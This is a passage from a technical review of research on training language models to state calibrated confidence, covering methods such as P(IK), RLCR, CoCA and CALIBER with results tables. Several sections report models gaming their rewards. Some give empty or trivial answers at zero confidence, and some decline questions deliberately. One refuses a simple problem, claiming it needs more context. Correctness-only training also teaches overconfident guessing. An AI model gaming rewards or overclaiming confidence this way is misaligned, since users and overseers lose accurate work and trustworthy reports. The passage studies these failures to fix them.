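Lin and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2022 on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. They built CalibratedMath, a suite of 21 kinds of arithmetic question, and split most of them into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format. GPT-3's accuracy varied widely between sub-tasks, so no single confidence level could suit them all. Its strengths in arithmetic also differed from a person's, so copying how people express doubt would not have helped much.

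Lin and colleagues labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task. They drew 100 questions from each sub-task, recorded GPT-3's answers and counted the correct ones. If 19 were correct, they labelled all 100 answers "Confidence: 19%", including the correct ones. Such labels are crude. They point out that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

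GPT-3 was trained on addition and subtraction, along with related tasks such as rounding, and tested on two other sets of questions. The first set had multi-answer questions, which have several right answers ("Name any prime number smaller than 100") and were much easier for GPT-3 than the training questions. The second had multiplication and division questions, which were slightly harder. GPT-3's answers stayed fixed throughout, so only its stated confidence could change.

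The baselines for the trained confidence were the raw probability of the answer's tokens, a form of P(True) from a version of GPT-3 trained to judge its answers true or false, and the constant that scored best on the training set. Calibration error in the table is ECE with an equal number of answers in each bin.

| Method | Brier, multi-answer | Calibration error, multi-answer | Brier, multiply-divide | Calibration error, multiply-divide |
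|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained stated confidence | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Trained true/false probability | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Raw answer probability | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence had clearly the best scores on the multi-answer questions and the worst on multiplication and division. The constant's scores help explain this. Its calibration error is the difference between training and test accuracy, and its Brier score is A(1 − A) plus the square of that difference, where A is test accuracy. Solving for A gives about 57% on multi-answer questions and 18% on multiplication and division, compared with 26% in training.

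A constant forecast set to the true accuracy on the multi-answer set would have had a Brier score of 0.244. GPT-3's stated confidence scored 0.220 without access to that accuracy, so it had both adjusted to the easier questions and separated some right answers from wrong ones. On multiplication and division, a constant set the same way would have scored 0.146, better than the 0.155 of stated confidence. But the calibration error of 0.190 accounts for at least 0.190², or 0.036, of the stated-confidence score. Removing it would leave roughly 0.119 or less, which is better than the constant's score, so the stated numbers still contained some information. A post-hoc correction fitted on a few multiplication questions would have recovered much of the loss.

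The table doesn't show whether writing the number out is better than reading a probability, because the two versions differed in their training labels as well as their output. Stated confidence was trained on sub-task averages, and the true/false version was trained on single outcomes. The researchers could also stop training stated confidence early, when its fit to individual outcomes stopped improving, but they had no such signal for the true/false version.

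The result also depended on the format of the stated confidence. Replacing the numbers with five verbal levels reduced calibration error on multiplication and division from 0.190 to 0.106 but raised it on multi-answer questions from 0.164 to 0.240. The five levels had arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", which worked very slightly better than "low" and "high", so GPT-3 must have learned the scale from the training examples and not from the ordinary meaning of the words.

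Swapping the training set worsened calibration more. After training on multiplication and division, GPT-3's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.407 on the multi-answer questions, worse than the untrained answer probability (0.337). GPT-3 scored above 50% on few of the sub-tasks in the new training set, but on most of the multi-answer ones. Lin and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 would write a number such as "96%" only if that exact number had appeared in training. If so, a model that had rarely seen high confidence labels would be poorly prepared for easy questions.

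### What GPT-3 may have learned

Lin and colleagues think that GPT-3 already had internal features related to its chance of being right, and that training taught it to express them. Their best evidence is that GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated with 50 labelled examples in the prompt and no training as it was after training. Fifty examples cover only a tiny part of the suite, so GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned new features of difficulty from them that would also hold on other tasks. A linear classifier fitted to embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize a text) from a related GPT-3 model also generalized to multiplication and division, with a Brier score of 0.140.

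GPT-3 may instead have learned rules of thumb, such as that long numbers are hard. The researchers tested this with a logistic regression that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, the regression had a Brier score of 0.177, compared with 0.127 for GPT-3's verbal confidence levels (lower is better). On multi-answer questions, the regression scored 0.297, about the same as the verbal levels at 0.290, but GPT-3's numerical confidence did much better at 0.220. Rules of thumb could therefore explain a good part of GPT-3's calibration, but not all of it.

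Lin and colleagues cautioned that difficulty had shifted a lot between training and test, but content and format had not, since every question was short arithmetic. They called for tests in subjects such as history and biology, on other models and in longer conversations. They also considered supervised training less principled than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule as the reward.

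### Predicting which questions a model can answer

Kadavath and colleagues tested a wider shift in the same year. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown. These labels reflect the model's accuracy on each question, unlike the sub-task averages used for GPT-3.

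P(IK) is closely related to stated confidence. An extra output unit attached to the network produces it before the model proposes any answer. The researchers also tried having the model write a percentage, hoping that a few examples in the prompt would help it on new tasks, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trained one version of a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia questions alone. A second version also trained on arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on the math word problems in GSM8K.

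| Test questions | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier, trivia training | Brier, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Ranking transferred better than calibration. The trivia-trained model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the model trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low confidence to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Most of the errors on new tasks were towards underconfidence. That is safer for the pharmacist than overconfidence, but it means she looks up many answers that were right.

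GSM8K is the only new task for the model trained on four tasks. Broader training raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752, but it also changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The GSM8K Brier scores are misleadingly good because the model failed most of the problems, so uniformly low confidence scores well. AUROC on new tasks generally rose with model size.

P(IK) also responded sensibly to articles and hints in the prompt, which the training had not included. A model that only recognized hard topics would not respond this way. P(IK) was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it rose to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article. Hints on GSM8K problems also raised P(IK), even when they were wrong, but correct hints raised it more.

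To test whether P(IK) reflects a model's own knowledge or only a question's general difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different texts. The first model's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on trivia questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the second model got right. The second model's P(IK) averaged 0.477 on questions that only it got right and 0.409 on those that only the first got right. Each model therefore had some information about its own knowledge, but the difference of about six points is small compared with the models' overall ability to tell known from unknown questions.

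### Training on graded answers

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) trained open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters to judge their own answers. The training data were the models' answers to about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, each labeled only as right or wrong. The best version used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. It read confidence from the probability of a token standing for "yes", so the model again did not write its confidence as a number. The model used the added weights only to judge answers and produced the answers with its original weights.

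Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Training also needed a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions, which reduced average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108. AUROC barely changed (from 0.702 to 0.716), so the penalty mainly helped calibration.

Kapoor and colleagues then tested several kinds of shift. The training data contained almost no social science, but confidence was about as good there as in other subjects. Models trained on multiple-choice questions also worked on open-ended ones, and vice versa. Going from multiple choice to open-ended was harder, and a classifier on the frozen model's last layer failed at it, while the LoRA version succeeded. On questions with no known answer, trained models gave lower confidence than untrained ones.

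The hardest test was programming, which the training data did not include. The models tried 62 easy problems from a coding site, and the experiment compared their trained confidence with the same models' untrained true/false probability. Both signals had a temperature fitted on the original data, so the experiment tests training plus temperature scaling against temperature scaling alone.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, scaling alone | ECE, training plus scaling | AUROC, scaling alone | AUROC, training plus scaling |
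|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.032 | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.274 | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.210 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

Training improved the ranking for every model but made calibration slightly worse for two of the three. The trained Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 21% of the problems, and if it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 77%. The samples are also very small. LLaMA wrote only two correct programs for 62 problems (3.2%), so its AUROC of 0.800 depends on where those two fell in the ranking.

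Kapoor and colleagues also tested what the models had learned. They kept the right-or-wrong labels but replaced the answers in the training data with unrelated wrong ones, so that only the question could help predict the label. The resulting model did about as well as the frozen-layer classifier and much worse than the one trained on real answers. Part of the skill is therefore knowing which questions are hard, and the rest is judging the particular answer. Neither part requires a model to have privileged knowledge of itself, and Mistral-7B predicted LLaMA-2-7B's errors better than LLaMA-2-7B did.

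### Labels from repeated sampling

More recent methods return to written confidence and take the labels from repeated sampling. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, sampled 100 answers to each question and counted how often each distinct answer came up. They used isotonic regression, a post-hoc calibration method, to turn these frequencies into probabilities of being correct. They then sorted the probabilities into five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and trained the model to write the level after its answer. The trained model needs only one response per question to report its confidence.

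On MMLU, a set of questions from 57 academic subjects, the trained Llama-3B reached an AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.644 for its calibrated token probabilities and 0.548 for prompting alone. On SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, the corresponding figures were 0.784, 0.531 and 0.545. Before training, the SocialIQA answers that Llama marked with the lowest confidence were right slightly more often (68%) than those it marked with the highest (65%).

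The method can reduce accuracy. Llama-3B answered 53% of the MMLU questions correctly after training, compared with 61% with prompting alone. This is partly because the training data must include wrong answers for the model to learn when to state low confidence, and the model may also learn to give those answers. In a smaller model, allowing two wrong answers per question in the training data raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.751 but cut accuracy from 53% to 45%. The calibration questions also have to be new to the model. For a model that had already trained on them, plain token probabilities had a higher AUROC than stated confidence (0.892 against 0.873).

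Hager and colleagues left shifts to new domains for future work. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested such shifts in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They used similar labels to train two larger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. GPT-4.1-mini improved greatly on new questions of the same kinds. On GSM8K, its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Its accuracy across the three sets hardly changed. Both models also improved, though by less, on medical questions, legal questions and common misconceptions, which were not in the training data.

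A second experiment in the same study gives some evidence against a general skill. It trained models to pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. If a model learned to use one internal estimate of its own reliability, training on either this task or stated confidence should help with the other, but it did not do so reliably. Training on both together gave broader gains, which suggests that the models learned each form of report partly separately.

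Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, a 2026 conference paper, report better transfer with a method called CogAlign. It fixes a target for each question in advance, as supervised training does, but uses reinforcement learning to move the stated number towards it. The target depends on ten sampled answers. Let a be the share that are correct, u the share that amount to "I don't know", and h the spread of the remaining answers, from 0 if they are all alike to 1 if all ten differ:

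target = 0.25 · (1 − u) · (1 − h), if a = 0

target = a + 0.25 · (1 − a) · h, if a > 0

In the second case, h also counts the "I don't know" answers. The second line is sensible because a correct answer with many weak competitors is more likely to rank first than one with a single strong competitor. The first line is harder to defend as a probability of being correct, because it rewards the model for reporting how consistently it gives an answer, even when the answer is wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the target is 0.25, but if it gives ten different wrong answers, the target is 0.

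Even so, the measured calibration was good. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on trivia and everyday questions, then tested them on four other sets covering science, sports, multi-step reasoning and school exams. On the new sets, average ECE fell from 0.275 before training to 0.066 for Llama, and from 0.234 to 0.061 for Mistral. Both averages were slightly lower than on the familiar questions. The strongest competing method, an earlier reinforcement learning method named RewardingDoubt, had a lower ECE in two of the eight comparisons, including sports questions with Llama (0.075 against 0.140).

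This test is easier than it looks because the new sets were about as hard as the old ones (Llama's accuracy averaged 69% on the new sets and 70% on the old). A model that had learned only its usual success rate would have needed little adjustment. Llama's ECE was highest on sports questions, where its accuracy was lowest (59%). On the school exam questions, its ECE was only 0.026, but its AUROC was 0.599, and stating 78% confidence in every answer would have been about as well calibrated.

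### Why low-confidence examples matter

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, reports a rare negative result. He preregistered the method, measures and stopping rule. The model was Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google that stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the confidence label by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers.

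The training failed, with AUROC on new trivia questions falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered rule required stopping at that point. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence labels, so the model could fit the data by writing "95%" every time.

Cacioli then repeated the training on all 2,000 questions, a change he had not registered in advance. AUROC on trivia rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 he got from the model's token probabilities. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the gain came from the labels. But a classifier on the untrained model's last layer reached 0.805, so the stated confidence still didn't reflect all the available information.

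The rescued model also stated only two confidence levels: 95% for about half its answers, of which 77% were right, and 5% for the other half, of which 22% were right. Cacioli did not compute ECE, but these figures imply a value of about 0.18. This pattern comes from the labels, since the model had got either none or all ten samples right on 85% of the training questions. Accuracy on trivia again fell by more than seven points, so the training changed the answers as well as the stated confidence.

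The evidence of transfer is weaker still. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy also jumped from 54% to 77%, which Cacioli could not explain, and the format of the answers changed. The shuffled control produced a readable answer to just 66 of 498 questions, too few to rule out that the change in format contributed to the result. All of these results come from one model and one training run.

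Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found the same shortage of low numbers in three newer models, which stated confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. Their method, CalibSFT, gives each response the label

c = 0.5 · q + 0.5 · z

where q is the share of 50 sampled responses to the question that are right, and z is 1 if this response is right and 0 if not. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right responses get 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. The average label is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the labels match the success rate while also separating good responses from bad.

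In Wang and colleagues' data, 61% of these labels were exactly 0 or 1, similar to Cacioli's data, so they drew an equal number of responses for each label value. This distorts the success rates that the labels were built to match, but they report that calibration stayed about the same and the model used a wider range of confidence values. They also trained the model to copy reasoning and answers only from correct responses, but to learn confidence from all responses. This directly addresses the loss of accuracy in the earlier methods.

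Wang and colleagues run CalibSFT before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for well-calibrated confidence scores but can teach it only from scores it produces. Across 16 sets of mathematical and general reasoning problems, adding CalibSFT improved calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, with similar accuracy.

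## Reinforcement learning for stated confidence

Supervised training uses labels that the developer computes before training starts, so they go out of date if training changes how often the model is right. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring answers the model has just given, so the target changes with the model's ability. The model answers a question, states its confidence and receives a reward that depends on both, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. This kind of training has produced the strongest evidence that stated confidence can stay useful on a new subject.

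### Why rewarding correctness breeds overconfidence

The usual reward for training a reasoning model is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing right, a guess earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model learns to guess. A lucky guess also earns as much as a sound derivation. The reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so training does not correct it.

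Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but after training its ECE was 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50. A model that states 100% confidence every time has an ECE equal to its error rate. The trained model's error rate was also 0.37, so it was in effect stating 100% confidence in every answer. On six other question sets, its ECE rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46, again equal to its error rate.

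### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues replaced the usual reward with one they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). It subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward for correctness:

R = y − (q − y)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence receives a reward of 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong.

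The two terms might seem to conflict, because the surest way to get a squared error of zero is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and mark it 0%. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. The average squared error is then (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the average reward is

E[R] = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the best confidence to state is therefore p. Stating p earns an average reward of p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With honest reporting, an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.81 on average, one with a 70% chance earns 0.49, and one that is certain to be wrong earns 0. Claiming 100% confidence in the 70% answer lowers its average reward to 0.40.

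The correctness term is essential. Without it, the expected reward for honest reporting is −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct and 0 for one that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained on the squared error alone, the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which produced a perfect ECE and Brier score but zero accuracy.

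Their theorem covers other penalties too. Let λ be the reward for a right answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for stating p when the answer turns out right or wrong. Better answers never earn less than worse ones if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ, for every p from 0 to 1.

For the squared error, the left side is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, the penalty is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. The left side is then log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed λ is enough. With λ = 1, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is marked 50% gets an average reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer marked 0% gets 0.

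The theorem describes the best a model could do on its training questions. It does not guarantee that training achieves this, or that the model will estimate p accurately on a different kind of question.

### When the model gives up on purpose

Damani and colleagues first tested the logarithmic score on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and had to predict the next draw or decline with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic score it declined nearly every time. With the squared error it kept predicting, was right 34.4% of the time, and had an ECE of 0.02.

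The same failure occurs on ordinary questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several rewards. One doubled RLCR's squared-error penalty, which makes the expected reward for honest reporting p(2p − 1). This is negative below p = 0.5, so giving up gets a higher reward there. For the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 0.65. The table gives accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, which makes a question harder if either was relevant.

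| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. On DeepMath-103K, a set of hard math problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to about zero. They did little harm on the original HotpotQA, where the model was right about 65% of the time. The break-even points predict this pattern only roughly. On the hard part of BigMath, another math set, the model solved about 32% of problems with or without the doubled penalty.

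Damani and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with the logarithmic score on HotpotQA questions. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. They suggest that the failure depends on the data and the size of the model. Their test may also have hidden some of the failure. A third of the training questions lacked both relevant paragraphs and another third lacked one, but the HotpotQA test questions had both, so the test would not show whether the model had learned to give up when evidence was missing.

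### Transfer to new subjects

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on 20,000 of these HotpotQA questions. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. They compared it with the model trained on correctness alone, whose answers they also scored with two classifiers and a linear probe. The classifiers, each a full copy of Qwen2.5-7B, read the question and the solution and predicted whether the answer was right. They differed only in whether they minimized log loss or squared error. The probe made the same prediction from the model's last-layer activations. The researchers then repeated the experiment, training on 15,000 mathematics problems instead.

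| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six new sets | AUROC, six new sets | ECE, mathematics | ECE, five new sets | AUROC, five new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Log-loss classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Squared-error classifier | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
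| Probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The first three columns of figures are for training on HotpotQA and the last three for training on mathematics. RLCR had the lowest average ECE and the highest average AUROC on new datasets in both experiments. It lost little accuracy compared with correctness-only training. After HotpotQA training, the RLCR model got 62.1% right on HotpotQA and 56.2% on the new datasets, while the correctness-only model got 63.0% and 53.9%. After mathematics training, the RLCR model got 50.9% right on the new datasets and the correctness-only model got 52.5%.

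An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and it is an average over test sets with very different results. The next table compares RLCR with the log-loss classifier after training on HotpotQA. SimpleQA covers obscure facts, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and MATH-500 covers competition mathematics.

| Test set | RLCR accuracy | RLCR ECE | Classifier ECE | RLCR AUROC | Classifier AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
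| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

RLCR has a lower average ECE than the classifier only because of SimpleQA. Over the other five sets, its ECE averages 0.18, slightly worse than the classifier's 0.16. Its ranking advantage is more robust, because it had the higher AUROC on all six sets.

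The errors match what a change in difficulty would produce. Assuming the RLCR model was overconfident at every confidence level on SimpleQA and underconfident at every level on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a gap of only about 15 percentage points. Accuracy differed by 79 points. The model had learned to distinguish better answers from worse ones within a subject, but its confidence adjusted little to how hard the subject was for it.

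The classifiers' confidence levels were even less stable. The squared-error classifier had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA but 0.63 on GSM8K, where 80.1% of the answers it judged were right. It must have given low confidence to nearly every answer in both sets. The other classifier, trained on the same examples, was overconfident on SimpleQA.

On mathematics, its training domain, RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.67, against 0.78 for both classifiers. Damani and colleagues added a short round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning, using 500 analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 on mathematics and 0.66 on the new sets, and cut ECE on the new sets to 0.18. But accuracy on the new sets fell to 43.8%, and the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt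 telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, and ECE rose to 0.21.

RLCR also improved calibration in two other models. After training on HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an average ECE of 0.20 on new datasets, compared with 0.48 after correctness-only training. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.17 and 0.29. None of these comparisons included a score calibrated with temperature or Platt scaling, though the answer-token probability had the best AUROC of any method on HotpotQA itself (0.72).

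### What might explain the transfer

Damani and colleagues offer three explanations, none of which they tested directly. Writing about uncertainty may help the model judge its answer. The model's accuracy changes during training, so it has to keep adjusting its confidence, which may teach it something more general than a fixed set of labels can. Because the same model solves the problem and judges the solution, its judgement can draw on what it computed while solving.

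In one experiment, they told the RLCR model to skip the written analysis and the correctness-only model to write one.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six new sets | Average length on new sets, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 300 |
| RLCR, analysis left out | 0.09 | 0.26 | 179 |
| Correctness only, analysis added | 0.34 | 0.39 | 221 |
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 142 |

The reward accounted for most of the difference in calibration, but the analysis also helped. RLCR's average ECE on new datasets without the analysis was slightly worse than the log-loss classifier's 0.24. But the RLCR model had trained with the analysis, so this test partly measures the effect of an unfamiliar format. A model trained without an analysis might do better.

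Another experiment suggests that writing an analysis and using one network for both answers and confidence are not enough to make confidence reliable on new datasets. The researchers took the model already trained on correctness and rewarded only its analysis and confidence. Its average ECE on new datasets was 0.25 and its AUROC 0.57, about the same as the log-loss classifier's. This supports the idea that confidence has to develop alongside ability, but the poor result may also be because the model started out stating 100% confidence every time.

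### Stating confidence before the answer

A model trained with RLCR states its confidence only after working out its answer. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a method called CoCA to train models to state their confidence first. A system could then send a hard question to a stronger model or a person without waiting for an answer. In their tests on mathematics questions, the CoCA model needed about 10 tokens to give its confidence, while an RLCR model needed about 840.

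In CoCA, the model states its confidence before it answers, so the confidence cannot depend on whether that particular answer is right. For each question, the model produces a group of responses, and the fraction that are correct, p̂, is the confidence target for all of them. The reward for the stated confidence s is −(s − p̂)², and the reward for the answer is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Each reward affects only its own part of the response, so the model gains no confidence reward by changing a single answer.

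When Li and colleagues instead trained the model first for correctness and then for confidence alone, it learned to refuse to answer. For example, it responded to a simple vector problem by stating a confidence of 0.003 and saying that it needed more context.

CoCA's main experiments trained the model on mathematics problems and then tested it on programming and factual questions. Like CoCA, the other methods in the table estimate confidence before the model answers. The outside predictor is a smaller Qwen model that sees only the question, and the probe is a small neural network. The results are for a 7-billion-parameter model.

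| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, code | ECE, factual | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, code | AUROC, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, prompted for confidence | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Outside predictor | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| CoCA | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The probe had a lower ECE than CoCA on factual questions (0.21 against 0.26) but a much higher one on code (0.71 against 0.16). The model solved 77% of the programming problems, so if the probe was underconfident at every level, its average confidence there was about 6%. It still ranked those problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.62. With the two smaller models, CoCA had a lower ECE than the probe on both new subjects, so the probe's advantage on factual questions was limited to the 7-billion-parameter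 model.

As with RLCR, the competing methods ranked questions better than CoCA on the training subject and worse on new ones. But CoCA lowered accuracy somewhat. The 7-billion-parameter model got 47.9% of the mathematics problems right, compared with 50.2% after correctness-only training, and the smallest model's accuracy on code fell by about ten points.

### Two estimates in one response

Before a model starts work, its confidence should equal the share of such attempts that succeed, and afterwards it should equal the probability that this answer is right. *CALIBER* trains both. The model states one confidence before it reasons, with the group's success rate as the target, and another after it answers, with the correctness of that answer as the target. The experiments trained a 7-billion- and a 30-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, and compared CALIBER with RLCR and with simplified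 versions of other methods under the same training procedure. The table gives ECE on the three new sets, using the later confidence where a method states two.

| When confidence comes, and its target | GPQA, 7B | TriviaQA, 7B | SimpleQA, 7B | GPQA, 30B | TriviaQA, 30B | SimpleQA, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After; this answer (RLCR) | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| After; success rate | 0.218 | 0.121 | 0.464 | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.492 |
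| After; average of the two targets | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.540 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.374 |
| Before; success rate (simplified CoCA) | 0.387 | 0.130 | 0.661 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| Before and after (CALIBER) | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE in five of the six columns. On SimpleQA with the larger model, the averaged target had a lower ECE (0.374 against 0.399), but CALIBER was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.673 against 0.599).

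The size of the benefit varies widely. On GPQA, the larger model had an ECE of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.731, so its stated confidence was both calibrated and informative. The smaller model's Brier score on GPQA was 0.246, worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by stating its own accuracy of 38% for every question. On SimpleQA, the smaller model was right 5% of the time. If it was overconfident throughout, its ECE of 0.296 implies an average confidence near 35%, about seven times its accuracy.

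Swapping the two targets mattered mainly on new subjects. On in-distribution data, the smaller model's ECE was 0.024 with swapped targets and 0.028 with the proper ones. On SimpleQA, the figures were 0.529 and 0.296, and the proper targets gave a lower ECE on all three new sets at both model sizes. A possible reason is that judging the question first teaches the model to notice an unfamiliar subject or format. The two versions also differed at the start of training, when CALIBER used a warm-up that rewarded only the early confidence, while the swapped version also rewarded correct answers.

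The simplified CoCA did far worse here than CoCA in its developers' own tests. With the larger model, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.495. The simplification removed the separate rewards for the two parts of the response. Li and colleagues had already tested applying both rewards to the whole response, and AUROC on code fell from 0.74 to 0.52. The training algorithm compares each response with others to the same question. Those responses all share one target for their early confidence, so if they also state similar numbers, the confidence reward hardly varies and the correctness reward outweighs it. CALIBER's warm-up is meant to prevent this.

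### A Brier reward that did not transfer

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result for squared-error rewards in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a squared-error reward on factual questions, then tested it on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. Its ECE was 33.3%, no better than the untrained model's 32.2% and worse than the 22.3% that the untrained model reached when it reasoned about its uncertainty first.

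Their own method changes the target. It samples several answers to each training question, converts them to embeddings, and builds a matrix of how similar the answers are to one another. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the matrix, scaled to add up to 1, the spread of the answers is their entropy:

H = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ

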